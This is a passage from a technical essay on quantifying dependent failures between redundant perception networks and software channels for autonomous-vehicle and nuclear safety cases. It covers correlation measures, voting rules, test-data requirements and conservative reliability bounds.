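All these figures are estimates. The 60% comes from 200 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) recommends bootstrapping for ρ or Cohen's κ, the chance-corrected measure of shared errors. The engineer repeatedly draws 10,000 images at random from the original 10,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the statistic each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the paper's simulations with a true κ of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, and wider when the classifiers were almost always right. The paper also reanalysed published comparisons and found that many reported differences between vision models could be due to chance.

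With video, the engineer should sample whole scenes instead of single frames. If both versions miss a pedestrian in one frame, they will often miss the same pedestrian in the next twenty, and counting these as 21 separate joint failures makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

### When one version is much better than the other

ρ can be small even if the second version is useless as a backup. Suppose that A fails on 0.1% of images and B on 10%, and that B fails on every image that A gets wrong. In a test with 10,000 images, A fails on 10 and B on 1,000, including those 10. B cannot correct a single one of A's failures, yet ρ is only about 0.095.

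This is the highest value that ρ can take at these error rates. If $p_1$ is the lower error rate and $p_2$ the higher, the probability of joint failure cannot exceed $p_1$, and putting $p_{12} = p_1$ into the definition of ρ gives

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

ρ can reach 1 only when the two versions have equal error rates. For the pair in the table, the maximum is 0.81, so their ρ of 0.48 is about 59% of the highest possible value.

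*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) argues that for this reason ρ should not be used to measure dependence between two events at all. One example is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892 and 1893, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died. The death rate was twelve times as high without vaccination, but the correlation between vaccination and survival is only 0.23.

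One of the alternatives that they recommend is Cole's coefficient, which divides the excess of joint failures by the largest excess possible at the given error rates. For positively dependent failures,

$$C = \frac{p_{12} - p_1 p_2}{p_1 - p_1 p_2}.$$

C is 0 if the versions fail independently and 1 if the worse version fails whenever the better one does. The pair in the table has C ≈ 0.59, and the pair with error rates of 0.1% and 10% has C = 1.

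κ has the same weakness as ρ, in a stronger form. For the pair with very unequal error rates, it is about 0.02. When two versions are equally accurate, however, κ has a simple interpretation, which Klein and colleagues prove. A value of 0.7 is what one would get if the second version copied the first one's success or failure on 70% of images and succeeded or failed independently on the rest. Since κ equals ρ in this case, the same reading applies roughly to the correlations of about 0.7 between retrained letter-reading networks.

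The ratio of observed to expected joint failures can also mislead, because it cannot exceed $1/p_2$. Camera and lidar detectors provide a real example. From the percentages that Cao and colleagues published for objects in driving scenes, one can calculate:

| Distance | Joint misses relative to independence | ρ | Lidar misses when camera misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 1.8 times | 0.16 | 28% |
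| Over 50 m | 1.2 times | 0.51 | 76% |

The detectors look less dependent at long range by the ratio, but more dependent by ρ. The ratio cannot exceed 1.3 there, because the camera detector misses 77% of distant objects. The last of the three figures is the easiest to use, since it is the probability that the lidar detector will fail when it is needed.

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten such statistics and doubted that they help much in building real ensembles. One problem is that several treat right and wrong answers alike. For example, one of the ten gives its highest possible diversity score to a group of three versions in which two are always right and the third is always wrong. It gives the same score when two are always wrong and one is always right, even though a majority vote is then always wrong instead of always right.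 Statistics that distinguish right from wrong, such as the share of images on which two versions both fail, were slightly more closely related to the accuracy of the vote.

It therefore seems best to publish the four counts in the table, from which a reader can calculate any of these statistics.

### Repeating the count within conditions

A single table mixes easy and hard conditions. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 images show night scenes and the failures divide as follows:

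| | Images | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Expected if independent | B fails when A fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 60 | 120 | 10 | 0.8 | 17% |
| Night | 1,000 | 140 | 180 | 110 | 25.2 | 79% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 300 | 120 | 6 | 60% |

The figure of 60% does not show that B is a good backup by day and a poor one at night. The split between day and night also explains part of the dependence. Because night is harder for both versions, they would share about 26 failures instead of 6 even if they failed independently within each condition. The other 94 joint failures must have other causes, which the engineer can look for by splitting the night images again, for example by rain or pedestrian size.

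The overall figures also depend on the mix of images. If the vehicle spends half its time driving at night, both versions will fail on about 5.6% of images, compared with 1.2% in the test.

Some useful divisions are less obvious than day and night. Cao and colleagues found that the lidar detector detected 20 percentage points more of the objects behind the car than the camera detector did, but only 7 points more of those ahead. They suspect the rear camera's wider lens is the reason. They left out weather and light because these vary by scene, and a label for the whole scene can't explain why a detector found one pedestrian in the rain and missed the next. A split by scene would still have been informative for a safety assessment.

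They also repeated the count with other detectors. The share of pedestrians that only the camera found was 13.7% with the best camera detector and 6.4% with an older one. A joint-failure table therefore describes a particular pair of detectors, and the engineer has to redo it after replacing either one.

Faults that rarely occur in test drives need separate tables, which the engineer can fill in by adding artificial faults to recorded data. Calibration errors are good candidates for this because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, each sensor still appears to work normally. Delays are also good candidates, since a delay of a tenth of a second misplaces a car approaching at 20 metres per second by 2 metres.

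Splitting the images by condition leaves fewer failures to count in each group. The 10 joint failures by day are compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18. If A never fails in the rain images, ρ is undefined and κ is zero, whatever B does. Neither result is evidence of independence, and the engineer needs more images of rain.

### Coverage and certainty for detectors

Nagao and Machida adapted coverage and certainty to detectors, which previously had such measures only for whole images. Suppose two versions process an image containing a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Neither version got everything right, so coverage and certainty by image are both zero. By object, coverage is two thirds and certainty is one third.

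Their definition includes false alarms. For an image $x$, let $E_i(x)$ be the set of version $i$'s errors, meaning its missed objects and false alarms, and let $O(x)$ be the set of all true objects and all false alarms from any version. Then

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\,\frac{|\bigcap_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad \text{certainty} = 1 - \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\,\frac{|\bigcup_i E_i(x)|}{|O(x)|}.$$

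An image with no objects and no false alarms counts as perfect on both measures.

To test the measures, they drove a car through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that generates exact labels. Five cameras at the front of the car, 30 centimetres apart, took 2,000 images each. In one series of tests, the same small network, YOLOv8n, processed the images from one to five cameras. In the other, one to five different networks processed the images from the centre camera. The table gives mAP under the "any version" rule:

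| Number of versions | Coverage, camera views | Coverage, networks | mAP, camera views | mAP, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.904 | 0.436 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 | 0.434 | 0.584 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.950 | 0.406 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 | 0.387 | 0.563 |

A second network raised coverage as much as four extra cameras did. Certainty fell in both series, to 0.687 with five views and 0.628 with five networks, because each added version brings another chance of error.

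The fall in mAP as cameras were added may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre, and attribute the outer cameras' weaker results to objects that appear displaced or hidden. To a camera 30 centimetres to the side, a pedestrian half a metre wide appears shifted by 60% of their width, at any distance. The shifted box overlaps the original one with a ratio of only 0.25, so a correct detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm unless the scoring corrects for the camera's position. Nagao and Machida mention no such correction.

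Combining the networks also helped less than it appears from the table, because the table starts with one of the weaker networks. RetinaNet alone had an mAP of 0.588, the same as four networks under the "any version" rule. The best combination in this series, four networks under majority vote, reached 0.609.

They then tested every pair and every group of three from seven networks, including three generations of YOLO. The three YOLO networks together had a coverage of 0.869, lower than the 0.904 of YOLOv8n paired with RT-DETR, which has a different design. Nagao and Machida conclude that networks with different architectures cover more of each other's errors. This is true of most pairs, but YOLOv5n and SSD, which also differ in design, had the lowest coverage of all, 0.842. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of any pair, 0.929, but their mAP under the "any version" rule was 0.551, lower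 than FCOS alone (0.570).

Such mismatches arise partly because the coverage measure counts misses and false alarms the same way. If an image shows four pedestrians, and A finds three, misses one and reports one who is not there, two of the five items are errors and A's coverage is 0.6. Adding a version that never reports anything raises coverage to 0.8, because that version shares A's miss but not its false alarm. Adding instead a copy of A that makes five extra false alarms also raises coverage to 0.8, because the two shared errors are then two of ten items. Neither added version detects the fourth pedestrian. Separate coverage figures for misses and false alarms would avoid this problem.

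Nagao and Machida also recommend the "any version" rule or a majority vote if coverage is high or far above certainty, and the "all versions" rule if certainty is high. They base this on correlations across the 35 groups of three, which were 0.72 between coverage and mAP under the "any version" rule and 0.47 between certainty and mAP under the "all versions" rule.

However, these correlations only show which groups do best under a given rule, so an engineer can't use them to choose a rule for a particular group. In all 56 pairs and groups of three, the "all versions" rule had a lower mAP than the "any version" rule, even where certainty was highest. A better reason to require agreement is that false alarms are especially harmful in the application, and neither coverage nor certainty measures that harm.

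One recommendation is to choose a third network that has low certainty with both existing ones. RT-DETR met this condition best and raised the coverage of FCOS and SSD from 0.929 to 0.947, compared with 0.941 for YOLOv11n. But low certainty can also mean that the candidate is bad. A version that never detects anything has the lowest possible certainty with every partner. It is safer to count how many objects each candidate detects that both existing networks miss.

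### Whether coverage limits every voting rule

Nagao and Machida state that for any voting rule,

$$\text{certainty} \le \text{reliability} \le \text{coverage},$$

where reliability is the probability that the system's output is free of error. They argue that no rule can recover from an error that all versions share, and that no rule discards a detection on which all versions are correct. Both statements hold for rules that only accept or reject the versions' own answers and always accept unanimous ones. They do not hold for every rule.

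Adding scores can produce a correct label that no version chose. Suppose the object is a van. Version A gives 0.50 to "bus", 0.45 to "van" and 0.05 to "car", while version B gives 0.50 to "car", 0.45 to "van" and 0.05 to "bus". Both choose the wrong label, but the totals are 0.90 for "van" and 0.55 for each of the others.

Averaging boxes can have the same effect. Solovyev, Wang and Gabruseva (2019), in *Weighted boxes fusion*, average boxes with more weight on the more confident ones, and note that this can repair cases in which every version's box is inaccurate. For example, suppose the true box is 30 pixels wide and 100 high. Two versions both place it 9 pixels too far to the right, but one places it 7 pixels too high and the other 7 pixels too low. Each box overlaps the true one with a ratio of 0.48 and counts as a miss. If the versions are equally confident, the vertical errors cancel,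 and the average box has a ratio of 0.54, which counts as a detection.

Solovyev and colleagues combined two detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The detectors had mAPs of 0.513 and 0.521, averaged over several overlap thresholds up to 0.95. Averaging the boxes raised the score to 0.534, while keeping only the most confident box in each group gave 0.527. Better box placement probably accounts for part of the difference.

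The lower limit can fail when objects are close together. Many systems delete any box that overlaps a more confident one too much, on the assumption that both mark the same object. If two people stand side by side, this step may remove one of them even when both versions found both people. The removed person still counts as safe under Certainty but is missing from the system's output.

Averaging doesn't help if no version reports the object. For complete misses, coverage is a real upper limit on any rule that uses only the reported boxes. An engineer who counts complete misses separately from badly placed boxes can therefore still apply the limit to complete misses, where it matters most.

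Even where the upper limit holds, a system may be unable to reach it. It would have to accept a detection made by only one version when the object is there and reject it when it is not, which requires already knowing whether the object is there.

### How much of the possible gain a vote delivers

Nogueira and colleagues measured the benefit of voting as a fraction of what it would be if the versions' errors were independent. They studied programs written by language models, but their method also works for perception.

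The study used 224 programming problems from a contest-style collection, leaving out those that were trivial or impossible for most models. Twelve models wrote solutions in five programming languages with three styles of prompt, five times for each combination. The models were mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so current models may give different figures. About 41% of the programs failed three basic tests and were excluded. The rest were run on ten ordinary tests per problem and, on average, about 21 edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size.

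If two programs fail $F_1$ and $F_2$ of $T$ tests, and each program's failures are scattered at random over the tests, the expected number of shared failures is $F_1F_2/T$. This is the calculation that gave 6 for the pair of image classifiers. With $O$ shared failures observed, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{O - F_1F_2/T}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_1F_2(T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}}}.$$

For the image classifiers, Z is about 48, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But a large Z does not by itself mean strong dependence, because Z equals $\rho\sqrt{T-1}$. With a tenth as many images in the same proportions, ρ would be the same but Z would be only about 15.

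Z averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, but most of this increase comes from the larger number of edge cases. With ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, the averages correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.68 and 0.77. This affects the conclusion Nogueira and colleagues draw from the increase in Z, that failures coincide more on difficult inputs.

For the benefit of voting, they defined redundancy effectiveness:

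$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{reliability of the vote} - \text{average reliability of one version}}{\text{reliability under independence} - \text{average reliability of one version}}.$$

Reliability here is the share of cases in which the program, or the majority of programs, passes every test for a problem. It rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five.

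When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness was only 0.27 with three programs and 0.24 with five. Mixing models raised it to 0.44. Mixing languages helped less, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all. This resembles the finding in perception that retraining one network helps less than changing its data and training objective.

Like the ensemble improvement rate, effectiveness compares an ensemble with the average version, so a high value does not mean the ensemble is the best choice. Mixtures of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were the most reliable model pairs, at 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

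Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem about the layout of numbers on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the numbers were arranged. So different failures in a test set can have the same cause. For example, two detectors that rely on seeing legs might miss different pedestrians in the test images, but both miss a person in a long coat.

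The formula for effectiveness also applies to vision if reliability means the share of images the system gets right. The three traffic-sign networks of Gao and colleagues had an average error of 3.44%, and their majority vote had 2.12%. If the networks had failed independently, the vote's error would have been about 0.31%. The effectiveness is therefore (3.44 − 2.12) / (3.44 − 0.31) ≈ 0.42, close to the value for the programs.

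A similar calculation works when one version backs up the other. Suppose B corrects A whenever A fails and B succeeds. If their failures were independent, A's 200 failures would fall to 6, but they fall to 120. The pair therefore makes 80 of the 194 corrections expected under independence, or 41%. This fraction equals 1 − C, where C is Cole's coefficient.

Engineers can use effectiveness to judge whether another version is worth its cost, but a high value can look reassuring even when the remaining failures are far too frequent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, votes among three programs reached an effectiveness of 94%, although they failed about forty times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently.

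## From shared errors to a system failure rate

A safety case needs a failure rate for the whole system. With two versions and the "any version" rule, the system misses a pedestrian only if both versions do, so the engineer needs the probability of joint failure. If both versions have the same failure probability $p$, it follows from the failure correlation, as in the comparison of letter-reading networks:

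$$p_{12} = \rho\,p(1-p) + p^2.$$

The term $p^2$ is the probability that both versions would fail if they were independent, and the other term is the probability added by shared failures. Dividing the sum by $p$ gives the probability that the second version fails when the first has failed, which is about $\rho + p$ when $p$ is small. If $\rho$ is much larger than $p$, then $\rho$ is roughly the share of one version's failures that the other repeats.

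To get a hazard rate, the engineer multiplies $p_{12}$ by the number of demands per hour. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a pedestrian stepping into the car's path. Suppose that each version fails on one demand in 1,000 and that a demand arises once every ten hours:

| ρ | Both versions fail, per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Improvement over one version |
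|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.0000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.001 | 2 in a million | 0.0000002 | 500 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.0000011 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 5 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 2 times |

A second version can reduce the failure rate by at most a factor of 1/ρ, however good both versions are. Correlation also reduces the benefit of improving the versions. If each version improves tenfold, to one failure in 10,000, both fail together 100 times less often if they are independent, but only 11 times less often if ρ = 0.01.

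The correlations measured so far are much higher than 0.01. They are about 0.7 for networks trained on the same letters and 0.16 for camera and lidar detectors within 10 metres. The versions measured fail far more often than once in 1,000 inputs, and ρ may be different for more reliable ones. But there is no general reason for ρ to shrink in proportion to $p$.

### Multiplying sensor failure rates

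In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), an engineer at Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, calculates the failure rate of a car with two sensing systems, one using only cameras and the other radar and lidar. His goal is at most one sensing failure capable of causing a crash per 10 million hours. He assumes that each system fails once in 10,000 hours and that they fail independently. Multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, ten times better than the goal.

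At ρ = 0.01, the two systems would instead fail together about once in a million hours, ten times worse than the goal. Weast says a car with this failure rate would be 20 times better than a human driver, but a fleet of a million such cars would have an accident every hour, which he thinks society might not accept. To reach the goal, ρ would have to be 0.0009 or less. Weast gives no measurement of how often the two systems fail together.

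His product also depends on the unit of time. A rate of one failure in 10,000 hours is one in 600,000 minutes. If both systems must fail in the same minute instead of the same hour, the same multiplication gives a joint failure rate 60 times lower. The calculation therefore needs an assumption about how long a sensing failure lasts. (There is an arithmetic slip as well: 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour is 300 million miles, not 30 billion.)

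A more careful argument comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which sets out Mobileye's safety model. Three subsystems each judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Instead of full independence, the argument assumes that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most $c$ times as often as independent ones would. If each has a probability of at most $p$ of missing a danger, a given pair misses it with probability at most $cp^2$. The vote misses it only if at least one of the three pairs does, so the probability is at most $3cp^2$. False alarms have the same bound, which gives

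$$P(\text{dangerous mistake}) \le 6cp^2.$$

The target is one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. If $c = 1$, each subsystem can fail once in about 77,000 hours and the system still meets that target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that they can test each subsystem separately, using on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion.

The bound is correct, but the saving depends on $c$, which they do not measure. For two subsystems with equal failure probabilities,

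$$c = 1 + \frac{\rho(1-p)}{p}.$$

At ρ = 0.01 and the failure probability just given, $c$ is about 775, and the bound rises to one dangerous mistake in 1.3 million hours. Bringing the bound back down to one in a billion hours would require each subsystem to fail at most once in 60 million hours.

Physical differences between sensors are a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, and so a small $c$, but they don't provide a value for $c$. In fog, a camera may miss objects while a lidar reports objects that are not there, because its light reflects off particles in the air. These different mistakes do not add up in the vote. But fog also weakens the lidar's signal from real objects, so the lidar can miss them too. Both sensors can also miss objects that are distant or hidden.

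### How much a failure-free test proves

Suppose that a version passes a test without a single failure. If its failure probability is $p$, the chance of this happening on $n$ independent inputs is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent inputs is about $e^{-np}$, which equals 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ inputs without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that $p$ is below $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A failure-free test on 3,000 images supports a claim of less than one failure in 1,000, and a claim of less than one in a million takes 3 million images. If the version fails once during the test, the 95% bound rises to about $4.7/n$. For 99.99% confidence without any failures, the bound is $9.2/n$.

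The rule assumes that the test inputs are a fair sample of those in use and that nobody changes the version after testing. If engineers retrain the network, they can't assume the result still applies.

Gottschalk and colleagues used this rule to estimate how many labelled camera frames it would take to show that a self-driving car's perception is safer than a human driver. Their starting point was the German death rate in 2019, about four deaths per billion kilometres. They then combined several assumptions:

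| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| Safety required relative to human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of the acceptable risk left for perception | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

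In the best case, 250 million kilometres at one frame every 10 metres is 25 billion frames. Multiplying by 3 for confidence, by 10 for the extra safety and by 2 for perception's share of the risk gives 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that most of these numbers are rough choices. The longer distance per accident in the worst case is ten times the first, to allow for deaths that the average driver did not cause. The spacing of 10 metres assumes that successive frames are nearly independent. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about a hundred. The researchers included frames without other road users in the total because automated cars have had fatal accidents in situations that people would consider harmless.

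Redundancy reduces the total test data needed if the versions fail independently. In the best case, the perception system is allowed one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Two independent versions meet this target if each fails once in about 71,000 kilometres, because their failure probabilities multiply. To be 95% confident about both versions, the engineer tests each at 97.5% confidence, which raises the factor from 3.0 to 3.7. Each version then needs about 261,000 failure-free kilometres. If the two versions are tested on separate data, the total is 52 million frames.

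The same calculation for correlated versions gives very different results:

| System | Failures allowed in each version | Frames needed |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 1 in 5 billion km | 1.5 trillion |
| Two versions, ρ = 0 | 1 in 71,000 km | 52 million |
| Two versions, ρ = 0.01 | 1 in 50 million km | 37 billion |
| Two versions, ρ = 0.5 | 1 in 2.5 billion km | 1.8 trillion |

At ρ = 0.01, redundancy reduces the test data by a factor of about 40 instead of nearly 29,000. At ρ = 0.5, testing the versions separately takes more data than testing one system directly. Testing both versions on the same frames would halve the two-version totals but not change the pattern.

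Adding a third version with similarly weak correlations brings the total down to about 6 billion frames. (Gottschalk and colleagues give 5 billion, because they swapped the correction factors for the best and worst cases.)

Like Weast's result, the figure of 52 million depends on the unit. The calculation treats each kilometre as one trial, so two failures anywhere in the same kilometre count as a joint failure. If each frame is a trial, the total falls to about 5.2 million. The better unit depends on how long a version typically overlooks the same object.

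### Why a very low correlation is hard to prove

These savings require evidence that ρ really is low, and collecting that evidence takes data too. Suppose that each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the engineer wants to show that both fail on at most one in a million. The second version may then fail on at most one in 1,000 of the inputs that the first gets wrong. By the rule of three, the engineer needs 3,000 failures of the first version, all of which the second gets right. Finding 3,000 such failures takes 3 million inputs, exactly as many as testing the pair directly. In general, the number of inputs is

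$$\frac{3}{p_{12}/p} \times \frac{1}{p} = \frac{3}{p_{12}}.$$

The failure probability of the individual version cancels because the engineer still has to rule out the joint failure, which is just as rare as before.

Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the precision of a measured correlation. If the true ρ is 0, its estimate from $N$ inputs has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$. To match the data savings of independent versions, ρ has to be no larger than about $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$, where $p_{\text{tol}}$ is the failure probability that the system may have. Showing this takes

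$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

inputs, where $z$ depends on the confidence level. The direct test takes $3/p_{\text{tol}}$ at 95% confidence, so there is no real saving.

The paper's printed values for $z^2$, from 2.706 to 13.831, are for a one-sided test, but its formula uses a two-sided interval, for which the values run from 3.841 to 15.137. A one-sided test would be enough, because only a high correlation is dangerous. The choice changes the amount of data required by less than half and does not affect the conclusion.

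Even this much data would not quite prove that the system meets the target. If ρ equals $\sqrt{p_{\text{tol}}}$ and each version fails with the same probability, the two terms of the joint-failure formula are about equal, so the system fails about twice as often as allowed. The formula for $N$ is also approximate, because independent versions would fail together only about three or four times in a test of this size.

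Gottschalk and colleagues make two further slips about votes in which at least $k$ of $n$ versions must be right. They write that such a system works if fewer than $n-k$ versions fail, but the condition should be at most $n-k$. Under the printed condition, a majority vote among three versions would fail after a single error. Their binomial formula is correct, but their benchmark for five letter-reading networks does not match it. At the stated accuracy of 92.45%, at least three of five independent networks would be right on 99.6% of letters, not 96%. The real networks did so on 92%, so they were further from independent than the paper indicates.

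A less ambitious claim can be supported with fewer test inputs. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and are tested on a million inputs. Independent versions would fail together about once, while versions with ρ = 0.01 would do so about 11 times. If the engineer counts 11 joint failures, the upper 95% limit on the joint failure probability is about 1.8 in 100,000. The pair is then demonstrably much better than one version, but the test cannot support a claim that the pair fails only once in a million inputs.

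### The beta factor

Hardware engineers have long dealt with the same problem by estimating how many failures have a common cause. The most widely used model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures comes from such causes and affects both channels, while the rest are independent. For two similar channels,

$$p_{12} \approx \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2.$$

This is almost the earlier formula with β in place of ρ. If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and β is 5%, both fail on about 5 demands in 100,000. Multiplying the two failure rates would give one in a million.

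Engineers can estimate β from operating records, which the nuclear industry has collected for decades. Engineers without such records can use the 37-question checklist in IEC 61508, which covers topics such as the separation of the channels, their diversity and the control of their environment. The answers produce a score, which a table converts into β.

The formula also works for trained networks if β comes from measured joint failures. The checklist does not give a suitable value because it was designed for hardware. Two networks could run on well-separated computers with different power supplies and still make the same learned mistake on most of the difficult images. Identical copies of a network have a β of 1 for learned mistakes, whatever their checklist score. The checklist is still useful for the cameras, computers and power supplies around the networks.

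A single β can also hide differences between conditions. In the earlier example of day and night images, the second version repeated 17% of the first one's failures by day and 79% at night. An engineer who applied the overall figure of 60% to a vehicle used only at night would underestimate how often the second version repeats the first one's failures.

### Conservative bounds from an assessor's doubt

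Another approach is to state how much confidence an assessor has in independence and then assume the worst about everything else. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, developed it after talking to engineers who were licensing a protection system with two software channels, either of which could bring the plant to a safe state. The engineers claimed failure probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in 100 for the channels and multiplied them to get one in a million. They hoped their cautious figures for each channel would make up for any modest dependence.

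Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this trades one kind of uncertainty for another without showing that the trade is fair. They ask the assessor for the probability $d$ that the channels fail together more often than independent ones would. With probability $1-d$, the joint failure probability is then at most $m = p_A p_B$. Otherwise, all one can say is that it is no higher than the failure probability of the better channel. The system's failure probability on the next demand is therefore at most

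$$(1-d)\,p_A p_B + d \min(p_A, p_B).$$

If each channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the assessor has a doubt of 10%, the bound on the system's failure rate is about one in 10,000 demands, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

Failure-free tests of the whole system can lower this bound. Bayes' theorem reduces the weight of each possible failure probability according to how unlikely it makes the test result. To stay conservative, Littlewood and Povyakalo put all of the assessor's doubt at the value $z$ that gives the worst answer after $N$ tests:

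$$\max_{z}\;\frac{(1-d)\,m(1-m)^N + d\,z(1-z)^N}{(1-d)(1-m)^N + d(1-z)^N},$$

where $z$ lies between $m$ and the better channel's failure probability. The worst value is not always the highest one, because a system that fails often would probably have failed during the tests. In the example, after 2,000 demands without a failure, the worst $z$ is about 5.4 in 10,000. The assessor's doubt falls from 10% to 3.65%, and the bound on the system's failure probability falls to 2.06 in 100,000.

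The required number of tests depends strongly on the initial doubt. Suppose one channel fails on one demand in 10,000, the other fails on one in 1,000, and the target for the system is one failure in a million demands. An assessor with a doubt of 10% needs 43,667 failure-free demands, while one with a doubt of 1% needs only 1,055. Without any assumption about the channels, it would take about 3 million failure-free demands to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the target.

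The same mathematics applies to trained networks as to conventional software, but the starting belief is harder to justify. In nearly every comparison, separately trained vision networks have shared far more errors than they would if they failed independently, so an assessor can't reasonably be 90% sure that a new pair is no worse than independent. If the doubt in the example were 90% instead of 10%, the bound after 2,000 failure-free demands would be about 5.5 in 10,000, which is about half the failure probability of a single version.

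The derivation works for any value of $m$, not just the product, so the assessor could start from a weaker belief that the evidence can support. For instance, the assessor might be 90% sure, based on joint-failure counts, that the second version repeats at most a tenth of the first one's failures. Then $m$ is one in 10,000, and after 2,000 failure-free demands the bound is about 1.2 in 10,000. This is about an eighth of the bound for one version, and it doesn't require the assessor to claim independence.

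Berk et al. (2017) use a Bayesian test design to calculate how much test driving a given safety target requires for redundant vehicle sensors with correlated errors. For autonomous vehicles as a whole, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that conservative Bayesian methods can support useful claims from limited prior knowledge, but that some reliability targets are still too high to verify in practice. It also warns that naive attempts to be conservative can produce overly optimistic results.

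Engineers can also gather evidence while limiting the risk. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes introducing a new type of vehicle gradually and using its safe operation so far to justify each expansion. This does not require knowing how the versions inside the vehicle are correlated. But updating the networks or moving to another city can weaken the evidence from earlier driving.

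### A channel simple enough to be perfect

In one special case, multiplying two probabilities is valid even though the channels' failures may be dependent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel A, which will fail occasionally, and a channel B so simple that it may have no design faults. It calls B "possibly perfect", where "perfect" means that B would never fail in the critical way, however long it ran.

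The idea arose from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code had no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and let $q_B$ be the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. Then

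$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \, q_B.$$

The product is valid because whether a channel is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. If A fails, the demand was probably difficult, so an ordinary second channel would be more likely to fail too. But a difficult demand can't make a perfect channel imperfect. Given $p_A$ and $q_B$, learning that A has failed therefore does not change the probability that B is imperfect. For two ordinary channels, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus the covariance of their difficulty functions.

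In practice, assessors have to estimate $p_A$ and $q_B$, and their estimates may be linked. For example, a failure of A in testing might reveal that the engineers misunderstood what the system was supposed to do, which would also cast doubt on B. Littlewood and Rushby cover such cases with a separate probability $C$ that a common cause defeats both channels:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + (1-C)\,p_A \, q_B.$$

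They consider one in 100,000 a plausible and conservative value for $C$. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing both probabilities to one in 10,000 would bring their product to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of $C$.

The evidence that B is perfect must be strong, such as a formal proof together with extensive testing. A single failure of B during its final assessment refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby say B must then be replaced entirely. B also adds its own false alarms, because either channel can trigger the safe state.

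A trained network can serve as channel A, since the argument needs only an estimate of its failure probability. It can't realistically serve as channel B, because image networks make errors even on ordinary test sets and "pedestrian" has no complete specification against which someone could prove a network correct. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, but a network that regularly misses pedestrians would not qualify either.

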